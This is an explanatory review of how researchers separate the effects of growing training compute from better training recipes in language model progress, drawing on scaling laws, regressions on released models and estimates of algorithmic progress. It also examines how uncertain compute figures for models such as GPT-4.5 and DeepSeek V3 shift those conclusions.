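# Separating the effects of scale from training recipe changes in language model progress

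## What counts as scale, what counts as recipe, and how a gain is measured

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers make one by choosing a network design, gathering a very large body of text and running a procedure that adjusts the network until its predictions get better. The models have improved fast since 2019. Over those years, developers used far more computing power on each model, and they also kept changing the text they used, how they filtered it, the network design and the training settings. Researchers disagree about how much of the improvement came from computing power and how much from these other changes. If it came mostly from computing power, progress should slow when spending on chips slows, but if it came mostly from better methods, a developer with modest hardware can hope to catch up.

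### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A model's size usually means N, the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the network. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. The network processes text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones, and D is the number of tokens it processes in training. In the main phase, pretraining, the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Its average error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text, so a lower loss is better. Post-training follows and includes instruction tuning, where the model learns from examples of well-answered requests, and reinforcement learning, where it gets a reward for good outputs.

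Developers also have to choose many values that training does not learn, called hyperparameters. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, list the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters), its schedule over the run, the batch size (how much text goes into one update), the optimiser and the ratio of the network's width to its depth.

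Training compute, C, is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) in a training run. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave the rule of thumb that later work adopted for estimating it. Passing one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND for a run with N parameters and D tokens.

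The rule gives about 5.9 × 10^23 operations for Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The rule is only approximate. For Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, it gives 5.0 × 10^23, about an eighth less than the 5.76 × 10^23 that Hoffmann and colleagues report. That error is small compared with the differences in compute between models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 models, and those at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times the compute of those at the 5th.

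### The scaling law

Loss falls with N and D in a regular way. A formula that describes this is called a scaling law, and the usual one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, which would remain even if the network were perfectly trained. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Everything above E is the reducible loss. To find the five constants, researchers train many models of different sizes (over 400 in this case) and fit the curve to their losses.

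*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the constants from that fit as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With Gopher's parameter and token counts, the parameter penalty is about 0.05 and the token penalty about 0.25. Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters, so its parameter penalty rises to 0.08, but its token penalty falls to 0.16. Predicted loss drops from 1.99 to 1.94 on nearly the same compute. A split between parameters and tokens is compute-optimal when no other split of the same compute budget gives a lower loss.

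If a developer keeps to the best split as the budget C grows, both penalties shrink at the same rate and the law reduces to one variable, C. Reducible loss then falls as C^-s, where s = αβ/(α + β), or about 0.154 with the constants above. On logarithmic axes, this curve is a straight line with slope -s.

The formula is still the common starting point. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists more than a dozen extensions of it, including ones for repeated data, numerical precision, optimisers and data quality. There are so many because the constants are specific to one recipe. New data or a new architecture requires a new fit, and even the floor E changes, because some text is harder to predict. So loss cannot rank two datasets, since a model trained on repetitive text will have a low loss on repetitive text.

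### Two meanings of scale

In the scaling law, increasing scale means increasing N and D while holding the constants fixed, and improving the recipe means improving the constants. In practice, the distinction is less clear because people use "scale" in two senses.

Scale can mean training compute or parameter count. Scaling up had come to mean adding parameters: apart from Chinchilla, the largest models that Hoffmann and colleagues tabulate range from 137 to 530 billion parameters, but none had more than 300 billion training tokens. If a developer keeps a model's design and trains it on twice as many tokens, compute doubles but the parameter count stays the same. The model has scaled in the compute sense, but in the parameter sense any improvement has to come from the recipe.

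| Change | If scale means compute | If scale means parameters |
|---|---|---|
| More parameters, same tokens | Scale | Scale |
| More tokens, same parameters | Scale | Recipe |
| Fewer parameters, more tokens, same compute | Recipe | Smaller scale, better recipe |
| Cleaner data, same number of tokens | Recipe | Recipe |
| New training objective | Recipe | Recipe |
| Retuned learning rate | Recipe | Recipe |

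Below, "scale" means training compute unless the sentence names parameters or tokens. Kaplan and colleagues use the word for parameters, data and compute together. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, took scaling up an old model to mean more compute, the parameters and data that go with it, and "some tuning, but nothing more clever than that". Under that definition, a retuned learning rate might count as scale.

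Some changes are hard to classify even when scale means compute. Training on more tokens usually means training on different tokens. OpenWebText, a public text collection from 2019, holds about 9 billion tokens, so a run as long as Chinchilla's would go through it some 155 times. In practice, a developer who wants a longer run gets new data, which also changes the recipe. Engineering gains are hard to classify too. FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out one step of the network's arithmetic, saves time and energy but doesn't change the FLOP count. It therefore doesn't count as a recipe gain when gains are measured in FLOPs, but it lets a developer afford a larger run, and the benefit then appears as scale.

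Post-training is even harder to classify as scale or recipe, because reinforcement learning uses compute, sometimes a lot of it. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute from parameters and training tokens using the 6ND rule, and they list fine-tuning among the things that make one developer or model more efficient than another. They therefore attribute gains from compute that a lab uses outside the token count to technique.

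### Compute-equivalent gain

A better recipe lowers loss or raises a test score, while more compute is a number of operations. To compare them, researchers convert the first into the second. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call the result the compute-equivalent gain. They devised it for post-training methods, but the procedure works for any recipe change:

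1. Train a model with compute C under the old recipe, with the compute-optimal split, and measure its performance.
2. Do the same with compute C under the new recipe.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old recipe would need to match the new result.
4. The gain is C′/C.

Suppose reducible loss under the old recipe is k·C^-0.05, where C is training compute and k is a constant, and the new recipe cuts that loss by 10% at every budget. To match the new recipe's loss at C, the old recipe needs a larger budget C′ that satisfies k·C′^-0.05 = 0.9·k·C^-0.05. This gives C′/C = (1/0.9)^(1/0.05) = (1/0.9)^20, so the old recipe needs about 8.2 times the compute. If loss scaled as C^-0.1 instead, it would need only about 2.9 times the compute.

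The new recipe removes a tenth of the reducible loss in both cases. But where the curve is flat, extra compute lowers the loss only slightly, so matching any given improvement takes a lot of compute.

Published slopes differ enough to change the measured gain. Gundlach and colleagues fitted 0.093 for small modern networks and note that a replication by other researchers found 0.092 to 0.106. The Hoffmann fit, which used different data and a different tokenizer, gives 0.154. The same 10% cut is equivalent to 3.1 times the compute at a slope of 0.093 and 2.0 times at 0.154.

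It also matters which loss the exponent describes. Kaplan and colleagues reported an exponent of 0.050 for total loss, with no floor subtracted. If a model has a loss of 3.0 and a floor of 1.9, cutting its reducible loss by 10% removes 0.11, which is under 4% of the total. On Kaplan's curve, that is equivalent to using about 2.1 times the compute. Mistakenly applying the 0.050 exponent to reducible loss would give 8.2 times.

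Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a reference recipe. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the compute used in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, while better methods made each operation 25 times as effective, for a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) define effective parameters and effective data separately. Each is the actual count multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the calendar date, and the two replace N and D in the scaling law.

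One can also state a gain as more capability from the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates gains both ways, but the saving in compute is the more common figure. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), reaching the pretraining loss of OpenAI's GPT-2 took 700 times less compute in 2026 than in 2019, when the model was released.

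### What the gain depends on

A figure like 700 depends on both the methods and how the gain is measured, and the slope is only one part of that measurement.

The measured gain depends on the performance level chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated how long it took for the compute needed to reach a given image-recognition accuracy to halve. Over the same years, the halving time was 7.7 months at 60% accuracy and 0.67 months at 88%.

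The measured gain also depends on the task. Davidson and colleagues looked at InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned on human examples and preferences. They estimated that the tuning was worth more than a 3,900-fold increase in compute for following instructions, but found no gain on many standard language tests. Their figures are mostly lower bounds because they worked from published results. If a tuned model beats an untuned one that had 20 times the compute, the gain is more than 20, but the comparison doesn't show how much more.

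The measured gain also depends on how carefully each model was trained. Hernandez and Brown found that matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute in 2019. AlexNet was trained for 90 passes through its images, but it was within half a percent of its final accuracy after 62. If training had stopped there, the factor would have been 30. In the same study, a smoother learning-rate schedule often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by two to four times, with no meaningful change in their final accuracy.

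The old recipe may also level off before it reaches the new recipe's result, and the gain is then undefined because no amount of compute would let the old recipe catch up. A single multiplier assumes that the new recipe helps equally at every compute budget. Gundlach and colleagues drop that assumption and write the gain as a function f(C), where the new recipe with compute C/f(C) matches the old one with compute C.

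### The missing combinations

All of this depends on knowing how the old recipe would have performed with more compute, which is usually unknown. Compute budgets and recipes changed together, so most results come from old recipes at old budgets or new recipes at new budgets. Few show an old recipe at a new budget or a new recipe at an old one.

How much of a gain comes from scale depends on how well the old recipe would have done with the new compute budget. Suppose reducible loss fell from 2.0 for an old, small model to 1.0 for a new, large one. If the old recipe would have reached 1.2 with the new budget, more compute accounts for most of the drop; if it would have reached 1.8, the recipe change does. The losses of the two observed models are equally consistent with both cases.

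Even with the gaps filled, the split can depend on which change is counted first. Suppose the old recipe reaches 1.5 at the new budget and the new recipe reaches 1.7 at the old one. Counting compute first gives each 0.5, while counting the recipe first gives the recipe 0.3 and compute 0.7. Both accounts are correct; they differ because the two causes reinforce each other. A Shapley decomposition, a reasonable convention borrowed from game theory, averages over the possible orders and would give compute 0.6 here. Mertens and colleagues use one to divide up the variation in test scores among their models.

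Researchers in some neighbouring fields did run the missing cases, and Ho and colleagues describe two. The first involves SAT solvers, programs that search for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. In 2020, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran 2019 solvers on 1999-era hardware and early-2000s solvers on 2019 hardware. The two pairings solved a similar number of problems, so software had mattered about as much as hardware. In the second, Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a digit-recognition network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had published in 1989. He kept its size but gave it a modern loss function, optimiser and safeguards against overfitting, which cut the error rate by 60%.

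This is harder with language models. Training with an old recipe at a modern budget costs as much as training a modern model and yields a worse one, so developers have no reason to pay for it. The old recipe may also fail at that scale. Patel and Han (2026) point out in *pretraining progress is mostly data* that much research on network design went into keeping large training runs from breaking down.

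### Experiments and observational estimates

One way to fill the gap is to run controlled experiments, often ablations, which change or remove one component and hold the rest fixed. Patel and Han trained seven model recipes on seven text collections in every pairing, which addresses the problem of missing combinations about as directly as possible. But their runs were small, with the largest using 10^19 FLOPs, while Meta's Llama 3 405B took 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four million times as much. Combining gains from separate ablations is also risky. Gundlach and colleagues found that a set of improvements gave a combined gain of 7.9×, while multiplying their separate gains had predicted 21.7×.

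Observational estimates use models that developers chose to release, which avoids the problem of size. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI (2026) describes two methods. In the simpler one, researchers pick a capability level and plot the least compute that reached it each year. In the other, they fit a statistical model of performance, compute and date to data from all the models. Both methods attribute to the recipe whatever gain compute does not explain. Cunningham and colleagues compare this remainder to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that measured capital and labour do not explain.

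When recipe progress is measured as a leftover, any error in the estimate of everything else carries over into it. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that this happens when labs differ in skill in ways that no dataset records. If the labs with the most data also have the best methods, some of the methods' effect is attributed to the data, and measured recipe progress comes out too low. If labs with better methods use less data, it comes out too high. Whitfill simulated a world in which methods improved by 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between dataset size and hidden skill lowered the estimate to 16.5%, and a correlation of -0.5 raised it to 93%. The exact figures depend on how much hidden skill one assumes, but the direction of the error does not, and nobody knows the sign of the real correlation. Experiments avoid this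 problem because the researcher, not the lab, decides which recipe gets which budget.

Large comparisons don't separate scale from recipe as cleanly as small experiments do, which leaves room for four views. Mertens and colleagues conclude that training compute explains most of the performance of the very best models. Ho and colleagues also give compute the larger share, but they find that recipe progress steadily reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss. Patel and Han attribute most of the recipe gains in pretraining to better data. Gundlach and colleagues trace most of them to a few changes whose benefits grow with a developer's compute.

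## The view that training compute drives the frontier

Kaplan and colleagues gave this view its first systematic support in 2020, when they found that loss depends strongly on scale and only weakly on the shape of the network. They varied the number of layers and the width of each layer while keeping the parameter count fixed. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. On their compute curve, where loss falls as C^-0.05, closing a 3% gap takes about 1.8 times the compute. That is a small penalty for such a large change in design, given that some of their loss trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude.

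A model's shape is only one part of its training recipe, though. All the models in these experiments were trained on the same web text dataset, so the result can't show that data or post-training matters little. (Later work also overturned the paper's rule for dividing a compute budget between parameters and tokens.) Testing whether compute still dominates when everything else varies requires models from many developers.

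### A regression on 809 released models

Mertens and colleagues ran that test on models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that the company Hugging Face ran for models with downloadable weights. They measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, with scores adjusted so that random guessing earns zero.

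Scores cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line through them would eventually predict nonsense. The usual remedy is to convert each score y, written as a fraction, into log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)). A score of 50% becomes 0, and the scale runs without limit in both directions. The regression is then

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β_c·log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

C is training compute, calculated with the 6ND rule, and β_c is the effect of a tenfold increase in it. δ depends only on which of three periods the model came out in, so it captures progress shared by all developers. ν depends only on the developer. Ten large developers each have their own value, and the others fall into three groups by the size of their models. ε is the amount by which a model's score is above or below the score predicted from its compute, release period and developer.

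The estimate of β_c is 0.79, so ten times the compute raises a model from 50% to about 69%, or from 90% to about 95%.

The other terms convert into compute as well. A period effect δ raises the score as much as multiplying compute by M would, provided that β_c·log₁₀(M) = δ, which gives M = 10^(δ/β_c). For the last period δ is 0.692, so M is 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5. A developer in early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times the compute to match a model from late 2024. The same conversion works for developers and for individual models:

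| Difference | As a multiple of compute | In log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute from the best early model to the best late one | about 5,000× | +2.9 |
| Shared progress from the first period to the last | 7.5× | +0.7 |
| Most efficient developer against the small developers | about 61× | +1.4 |
| 90th against 10th percentile of models, after removing developer and period effects | 41× | +1.3 |

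The strongest case for this view is that compute at the frontier grew 5,000-fold while shared methods improved 7.5-fold. These multiples exaggerate the difference because performance follows the logarithm of compute, but even on a log scale, the growth in compute is about four times as large as the improvement in shared methods. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to keep the lead without better access to compute, and that frontier progress may slow markedly if compute grows more slowly.

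The developer effects are their evidence for a "secret sauce", meaning proprietary techniques that rivals lack. Microsoft and Nvidia are estimated to be about 60 times as efficient as the small developers, and DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, only 2.3 times as efficient. The effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are positive but not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the regression doesn't show whether the best-known frontier labs have an advantage in technique.

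### How much of the variation compute explains

A large effect per unit of compute does not by itself show that compute explains most of the differences between models. For that, Mertens and colleagues use the Shapley decomposition. Here it divides up R², the fraction of the variation in log-odds that the regression accounts for. Compute's share is the amount it adds to R², averaged over all six orders in which one could add compute, period and developer:

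1/3 · R²(compute)
+ 1/6 · [R²(compute, period) − R²(period)]
+ 1/6 · [R²(compute, developer) − R²(developer)]
+ 1/3 · [R²(all three) − R²(period, developer)]

The shares of the three factors add up to the full R², which is 0.526 here.

In the full sample, compute explains 32% of the variation, developers about 14% and shared progress about 7%. The remaining 47% is specific to individual models and unexplained by these factors. Among 122 models from the major developers, compute's share rises to 45% and the unexplained share falls to 36%. Compute is therefore the largest single factor in the regression, but in the full sample it accounts for less of the variation than remains unexplained.

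The variation in scores that compute leaves unexplained includes the effects of fine-tuning and specialisation, but also errors in the compute estimates and any preparation for the test itself, so only part of it can be attributed to recipe. The way the sample counts compute also enlarges this variation. Most models on the leaderboard are fine-tuned versions of an existing base model and are assigned that base model's token count, and 770 leaderboard entries trace back to only 211 base models. Versions of the same base model therefore have the same recorded compute, which cannot explain any difference between their scores.

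The 32% Shapley share also depends on how widely compute varies in the sample. If every developer had trained with nearly the same budget, compute would have explained almost none of the variation, even with β_c unchanged. The estimate of β_c may also be biased, because labs choose their own budgets.

### What 80–90% at the frontier means

Mertens and colleagues' headline result, that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, comes from a different calculation, which splits up the scores of individual models. They attribute to compute 77% of the score of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% of the score of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model of the last period.

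A share of a score depends on the amount of compute used as the starting point. This amount must be positive, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The published coefficients reproduce both 77% and 88% if the starting point is about 10^18 FLOPs. With the same models and regression, starting from 10^21 FLOPs would make the shares 62% and 84%.

A share of improvement doesn't have this problem, because subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels the starting point. Mertens and colleagues report this calculation separately. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the adjusted score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7, the change of developer +0.3 and model effects −1.3. On these figures, compute alone accounts for more than the entire improvement, an even stronger result than the headline.

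The −1.3 comes from two models whose scores differ from what the regression predicts from their compute, date and developer. Llama 2 70B scored 30% against a prediction of about 15%, and GPT-4.5 scored 85% against about 90%. Llama 2 70B may have been unusually good for its compute and GPT-4.5 unusually poor, or the compute figure for GPT-4.5 may be too high. If the figure is too high, the regression would overestimate the effect of scale and partly offset the error with a negative model effect.

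### Checking the 5,000-fold figure

The two compute figures behind this view are 10^23.9 FLOPs for Llama 2 70B and 10^27.6 for GPT-4.5. The first is sound, because the 6ND rule with 70 billion parameters gives 1.9 trillion training tokens, close to the 2 trillion that Meta reported.

OpenAI has published neither number for GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues took their estimates for large proprietary models from the website LifeArchitect.ai, whose *Models Table* lists GPT-4.5 at 5.4 trillion parameters. Training a model of that size with 10^27.6 FLOPs would take over 120 trillion tokens. For comparison, Thompson (2026), who maintains the table, gives 33 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large model released more than a year later.

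Hardware estimates make the figure even harder to believe. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in the number format most common in training. The largest cluster in that range, running for the longest time at full theoretical speed, would have done 1.4 × 10^27 operations, about a third of the figure in the regression. At 40% of full speed, which is more typical, the range is 1.2 to 5.7 × 10^26 operations. Training Grok 4, a later xAI model, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, and Epoch AI has listed that as the largest known training run.

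A separate Epoch AI estimate puts GPT-4.5's training compute lower still, at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about one-sixtieth of the figure in the regression. Epoch labels this estimate low-precision and appears to have inferred it from benchmark scores. Inferring compute from scores builds a correlation between the two into the data, so the estimate is a poor test of how far compute determines scores. Thompson's estimates have the same weakness to a lesser degree, because he uses jumps on tests such as MMLU-Pro as one clue to a model's size.

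Keeping the slope at 0.79, the alternatives change the result as follows:

| Estimate of GPT-4.5's compute | Growth over Llama 2 70B | Contribution of compute | Share of the 2.5 rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27.6, as in the regression | 5,000× | +2.9 | 115% |
| Hardware, upper end | about 720× | +2.3 | 89% |
| Hardware, lower end | about 160× | +1.7 | 68% |
| Inferred from scores | about 80× | +1.5 | 59% |

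Compute remains the largest contributor in every row, but it no longer accounts for the whole improvement in the lower three. The negative model effect also shrinks, and it disappears in the last row.

The slope may also be too steep for the frontier. When Mertens and colleagues fit the regression only to the larger half of the major developers' models, ten times the compute adds 0.47 instead of 0.79. Shared progress adds 0.80, which at that slope is equivalent to about 51 times the compute. The 5,000-fold growth in compute then adds 1.7, only about twice as much as shared progress. This fit uses 61 models. Overstating the compute of the largest ones would also flatten the slope, so applying both this correction and the one in the table would partly count the same error twice.

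Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the proprietary figures are uncertain and repeat the analysis without them. The top model is then DeepSeek V3, with a score of 73.2% and a compute figure of 10^25.8. Compute contributes +1.5 to the improvement, but the total improvement is unclear because the printed components add up to +1.2, the printed total is +2.5, and the two scores imply a rise of 1.8. If the rise is 1.8, compute accounts for about four-fifths of it.

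That check overstates DeepSeek V3's training compute. DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a small part of the network. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion training tokens and 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. The figure of 10^25.8 matches the total parameter count, but compute depends on the active count. With 37 billion parameters, the 6ND rule gives 3.3 × 10^24, about four times the compute of Llama 2 70B. At the same slope, that increase predicts a gain of 0.5, roughly a quarter of the improvement. Most of the gain between these two models therefore came from something other than training compute. This is only one pair, but it was meant to confirm the result without guesses about models whose training details are undisclosed.

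### Below the frontier

Mertens and colleagues, who do not claim that recipes matter little everywhere, also measured how much compute a developer needs to reach a fixed, modest score of 15% on the adjusted scale. Among the major developers, the first model to pass that score was Google's Flan-UL2, which used 10^23.1 FLOPs. By the end of the sample, the model that passed it with the least compute was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which used 10^21.4 FLOPs, about 50 times less. When small developers are included, the reduction is about 8,000-fold.

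The breakdown is quite different from the one at the frontier. Using less compute lowered the later model's performance by 1.4 in log-odds, while shared progress raised it by 0.7 and the move from Google to Nvidia raised it by another 0.8. Shared progress was equivalent to a 7.5× increase in compute, and the difference between the two developers was equivalent to about 10×.

The regression applies the same 7.5× multiplier for shared progress at every model size, so the contrast is not evidence that better methods work less well in large models. The gain looks small at the frontier because developers also increased compute enormously. At a fixed score, there is no such increase, so the whole gain appears as a reduction in the compute needed. The true multiplier may not be constant across sizes. When Mertens and colleagues let the slope vary by period, the later slopes were somewhat steeper,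 but the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from no change.

The 50-fold reduction in compute also leaves out the training of the larger model from which Minitron 4B was made. Nvidia cut down a finished model with 15 billion parameters, then trained what was left to imitate the original, a process called distillation, on about 94 billion tokens. The 10^21.4 FLOPs cover only this distillation. The original model was trained on 8 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10^23 FLOPs, nearly six times as much as Flan-UL2, so including it would turn the reduction into an increase.

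Which count is right depends on the purpose. Someone who already has the large model can make many small ones with little additional compute, so the low figure is a fair measure of the compute needed to spread a capability, but not of the compute needed to develop it in the first place. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises the same difficulty about small models that learn from text a larger one has written. In both cases, using the 6ND rule attributes to the recipe some of the gain that came from scale. This error biases the evidence against the compute view, whereas the overestimate for GPT-4.5 biases it in favour.

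### Whether the relation holds over time

If compute sets the frontier, the best score attainable with a given amount of compute should change little from year to year. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this on about 7,000 models, many from the same leaderboard. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next.

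On MMLU-Pro and three other tests, the share of newer models under the old boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The MMLU-Pro boundary also held for further models that the researchers evaluated themselves, released as late as March 2026. This is good evidence for the compute view, and it fits the earlier regression by Mertens and colleagues, in which the period effects are 0.70 for late 2023 to mid-2024 and 0.69 for the months after that. All of the 7.5-fold shared gain therefore came by mid-2024, with no further gain in the rest of their sample.

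In mathematics, by contrast, the boundary kept rising on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, mostly among models trained with a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues also estimated the best attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model at the start and end of their data. It rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. These estimates hold parameter count fixed but not compute, so longer training accounts for some of the rise, though it would have helped on both tests. Model size seems to matter more for knowledge than for solving set problems.

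Mertens and colleagues find a smaller difference in the same direction. When they replace MMLU-Pro with MATH Level 5, shared progress rises from 7.5× to 11×, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of models rises from 41× to 186×. Compute still accounts for about three-quarters of the top models' scores.

### Reasoning models

Mertens and colleagues' sample ends when reasoning models were only beginning to spread. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. The regression leaves out ten reasoning models because the data don't include the compute a model uses while it reasons. When they are included, the Shapley shares don't change, but progress at the frontier appears to depend less on scale, although compute remains the largest factor.

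GPT-5, released in August 2025, does not easily fit the view. Epoch AI judges that OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet it did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. By Epoch's rough estimate, new reasoning methods let them reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believed that, even before GPT-5, OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model.

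Defenders of the compute view can answer that the saving in compute was temporary. Post-training needed little compute because it started from almost nothing, and by one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase it tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training soon takes up a large part of the compute budget, and further gains then require a larger budget. For this reason, Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still described progress as "dominated by scale", with training compute for frontier language models growing fivefold a year since 2020.

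That growth rate describes the largest training runs, which did not always produce the best models. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. At the slope Mertens and colleagues estimate, tripling compute corresponds to a gain of less than 0.4 in log-odds, about the difference between 50% and 59% on MMLU-Pro. Epoch AI also finds that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

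## The view that steady algorithmic progress does much of the work

Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5-fold gain from shared methods over a little under two years, or roughly 3× a year. The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress, from Ho and colleagues, is also about 3× a year. Algorithmic progress usually means the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given performance, whether from better algorithms or better data. The compute view and this one therefore differ less on the speed of algorithmic progress than on how much it matters. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, a steady 3× a year from better methods accounts for about 40% of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms. Over nine years, the gain from methods compounds to nearly 20,000×.

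### Estimating the trend from 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues needed tests old enough to compare a 2012 model with a 2023 one. They chose WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, an older collection of newspaper text. Researchers score models on both by perplexity, which is e^L, where L is the loss. The team gathered results from about 200 papers and ran 25 evaluations themselves. Of more than 400 models, 231 had the perplexity, publication date, parameter count and training set size that the analysis required.

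The usual scaling law has no term for the date. Ho and colleagues added one by replacing N and D with effective counts that depend on the year Y:

N_eff = N · exp[(α_year/α)(Y − Y₀)]
D_eff = D · exp[(β_year/β)(Y − Y₀)]

A model from year Y then performs like a larger model, trained on more data, from the reference year Y₀. Putting these into the scaling law gives

L = E + (A/N^α) · e^(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) · e^(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

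Each penalty now shrinks as developers use more parameters or data, and also as time passes. Fitting the formula divides the observed fall in loss between scale and time.

The team tried about 90 versions of this formula. They compared versions by leaving out one model at a time, fitting each version to the rest and predicting the missing result. Their preferred version has no floor (E = 0) because they could not estimate one from their data. Its predictions account for about 91% of the variation in the held-out results.

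The last step is to convert the fitted constants into doubling times. Ho and colleagues first reported β = 0.040 and β_year = 0.036, so effective data doubles every (0.040/0.036) · ln 2 = 0.77 years, or about 9 months. For parameters, they reported α = 0.068 and α_year = 0.004, which gives a doubling time of 11.8 years. Compute is proportional to parameters times data, so the two growth rates add, and effective compute doubles about every 8.7 months. Refitting the formula to random resamples of the data gave a median doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

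On these numbers, nearly all the gain came through data, but the split between parameters and data is unreliable. Neither the parameter trend nor the data trend is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. Resamples with a faster parameter trend had a slower data trend, so only the total is stable. The formula also cannot distinguish better training text from better use of the same text.

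The published version revised the figures. The preferred formula now gives a doubling every 6.1 months (90% interval 3.3 to 11.3), and pooling all the formulas gives 7.5 months (1.7 to 22.5). The headline estimate is still a doubling about every 8 months.

The much-quoted total of 22,000× comes from extrapolating a 7.5-month doubling time from 2014 to 2023, and no comparison in the data shows a gain of even 10,000×. The total is also very sensitive to the doubling time. Over the same nine years, 8.4 months would give about 7,400× and 6.1 months about 210,000×. Across the pooled interval, the total ranges from only 28× at the slow end to an absurd 10^19 or so at the fast end, which Ho and colleagues say they distrust. The extrapolation also assumes that new methods help equally at every budget, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute.

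Changes in how researchers ran the tests could also look like algorithmic progress. Splitting words into smaller tokens cut perplexity by about 30% in one older network. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model cut its WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59. That drop equals almost four years of algorithmic progress, which lowers perplexity by about 10% a year. Ho and colleagues expect the Wikipedia effect to apply to only a few models. They also doubt that testing practice changed enough from year to year to explain the whole trend.

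### Compute, algorithms and the Transformer

Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same nine years. Multiplied by the 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, that gives a 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute. On a log scale, physical compute accounts for 58% of the rise.

Ho and colleagues also ran a Shapley decomposition on the perplexity their formula predicts for pairs of landmark models. The share attributed to algorithms varies widely by pair. It is 44% between a simple recurrent network from 2012 and an LSTM, a more refined recurrent network, from 2016. It is 5% between a 2018 Transformer and GPT-2, released a year later, and 13% between the same Transformer and Gopher. In their summary, they attribute 60–95% of the improvement to compute and 5–40% to algorithms, though they describe the individual shares as illustrative.

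The algorithmic share shrank over time. Ho and colleagues think this was probably because developers began spending much more on compute, rather than because researchers were running out of ideas. They found no slowdown after 2018 when they allowed the rate of algorithmic progress to change after a chosen year.

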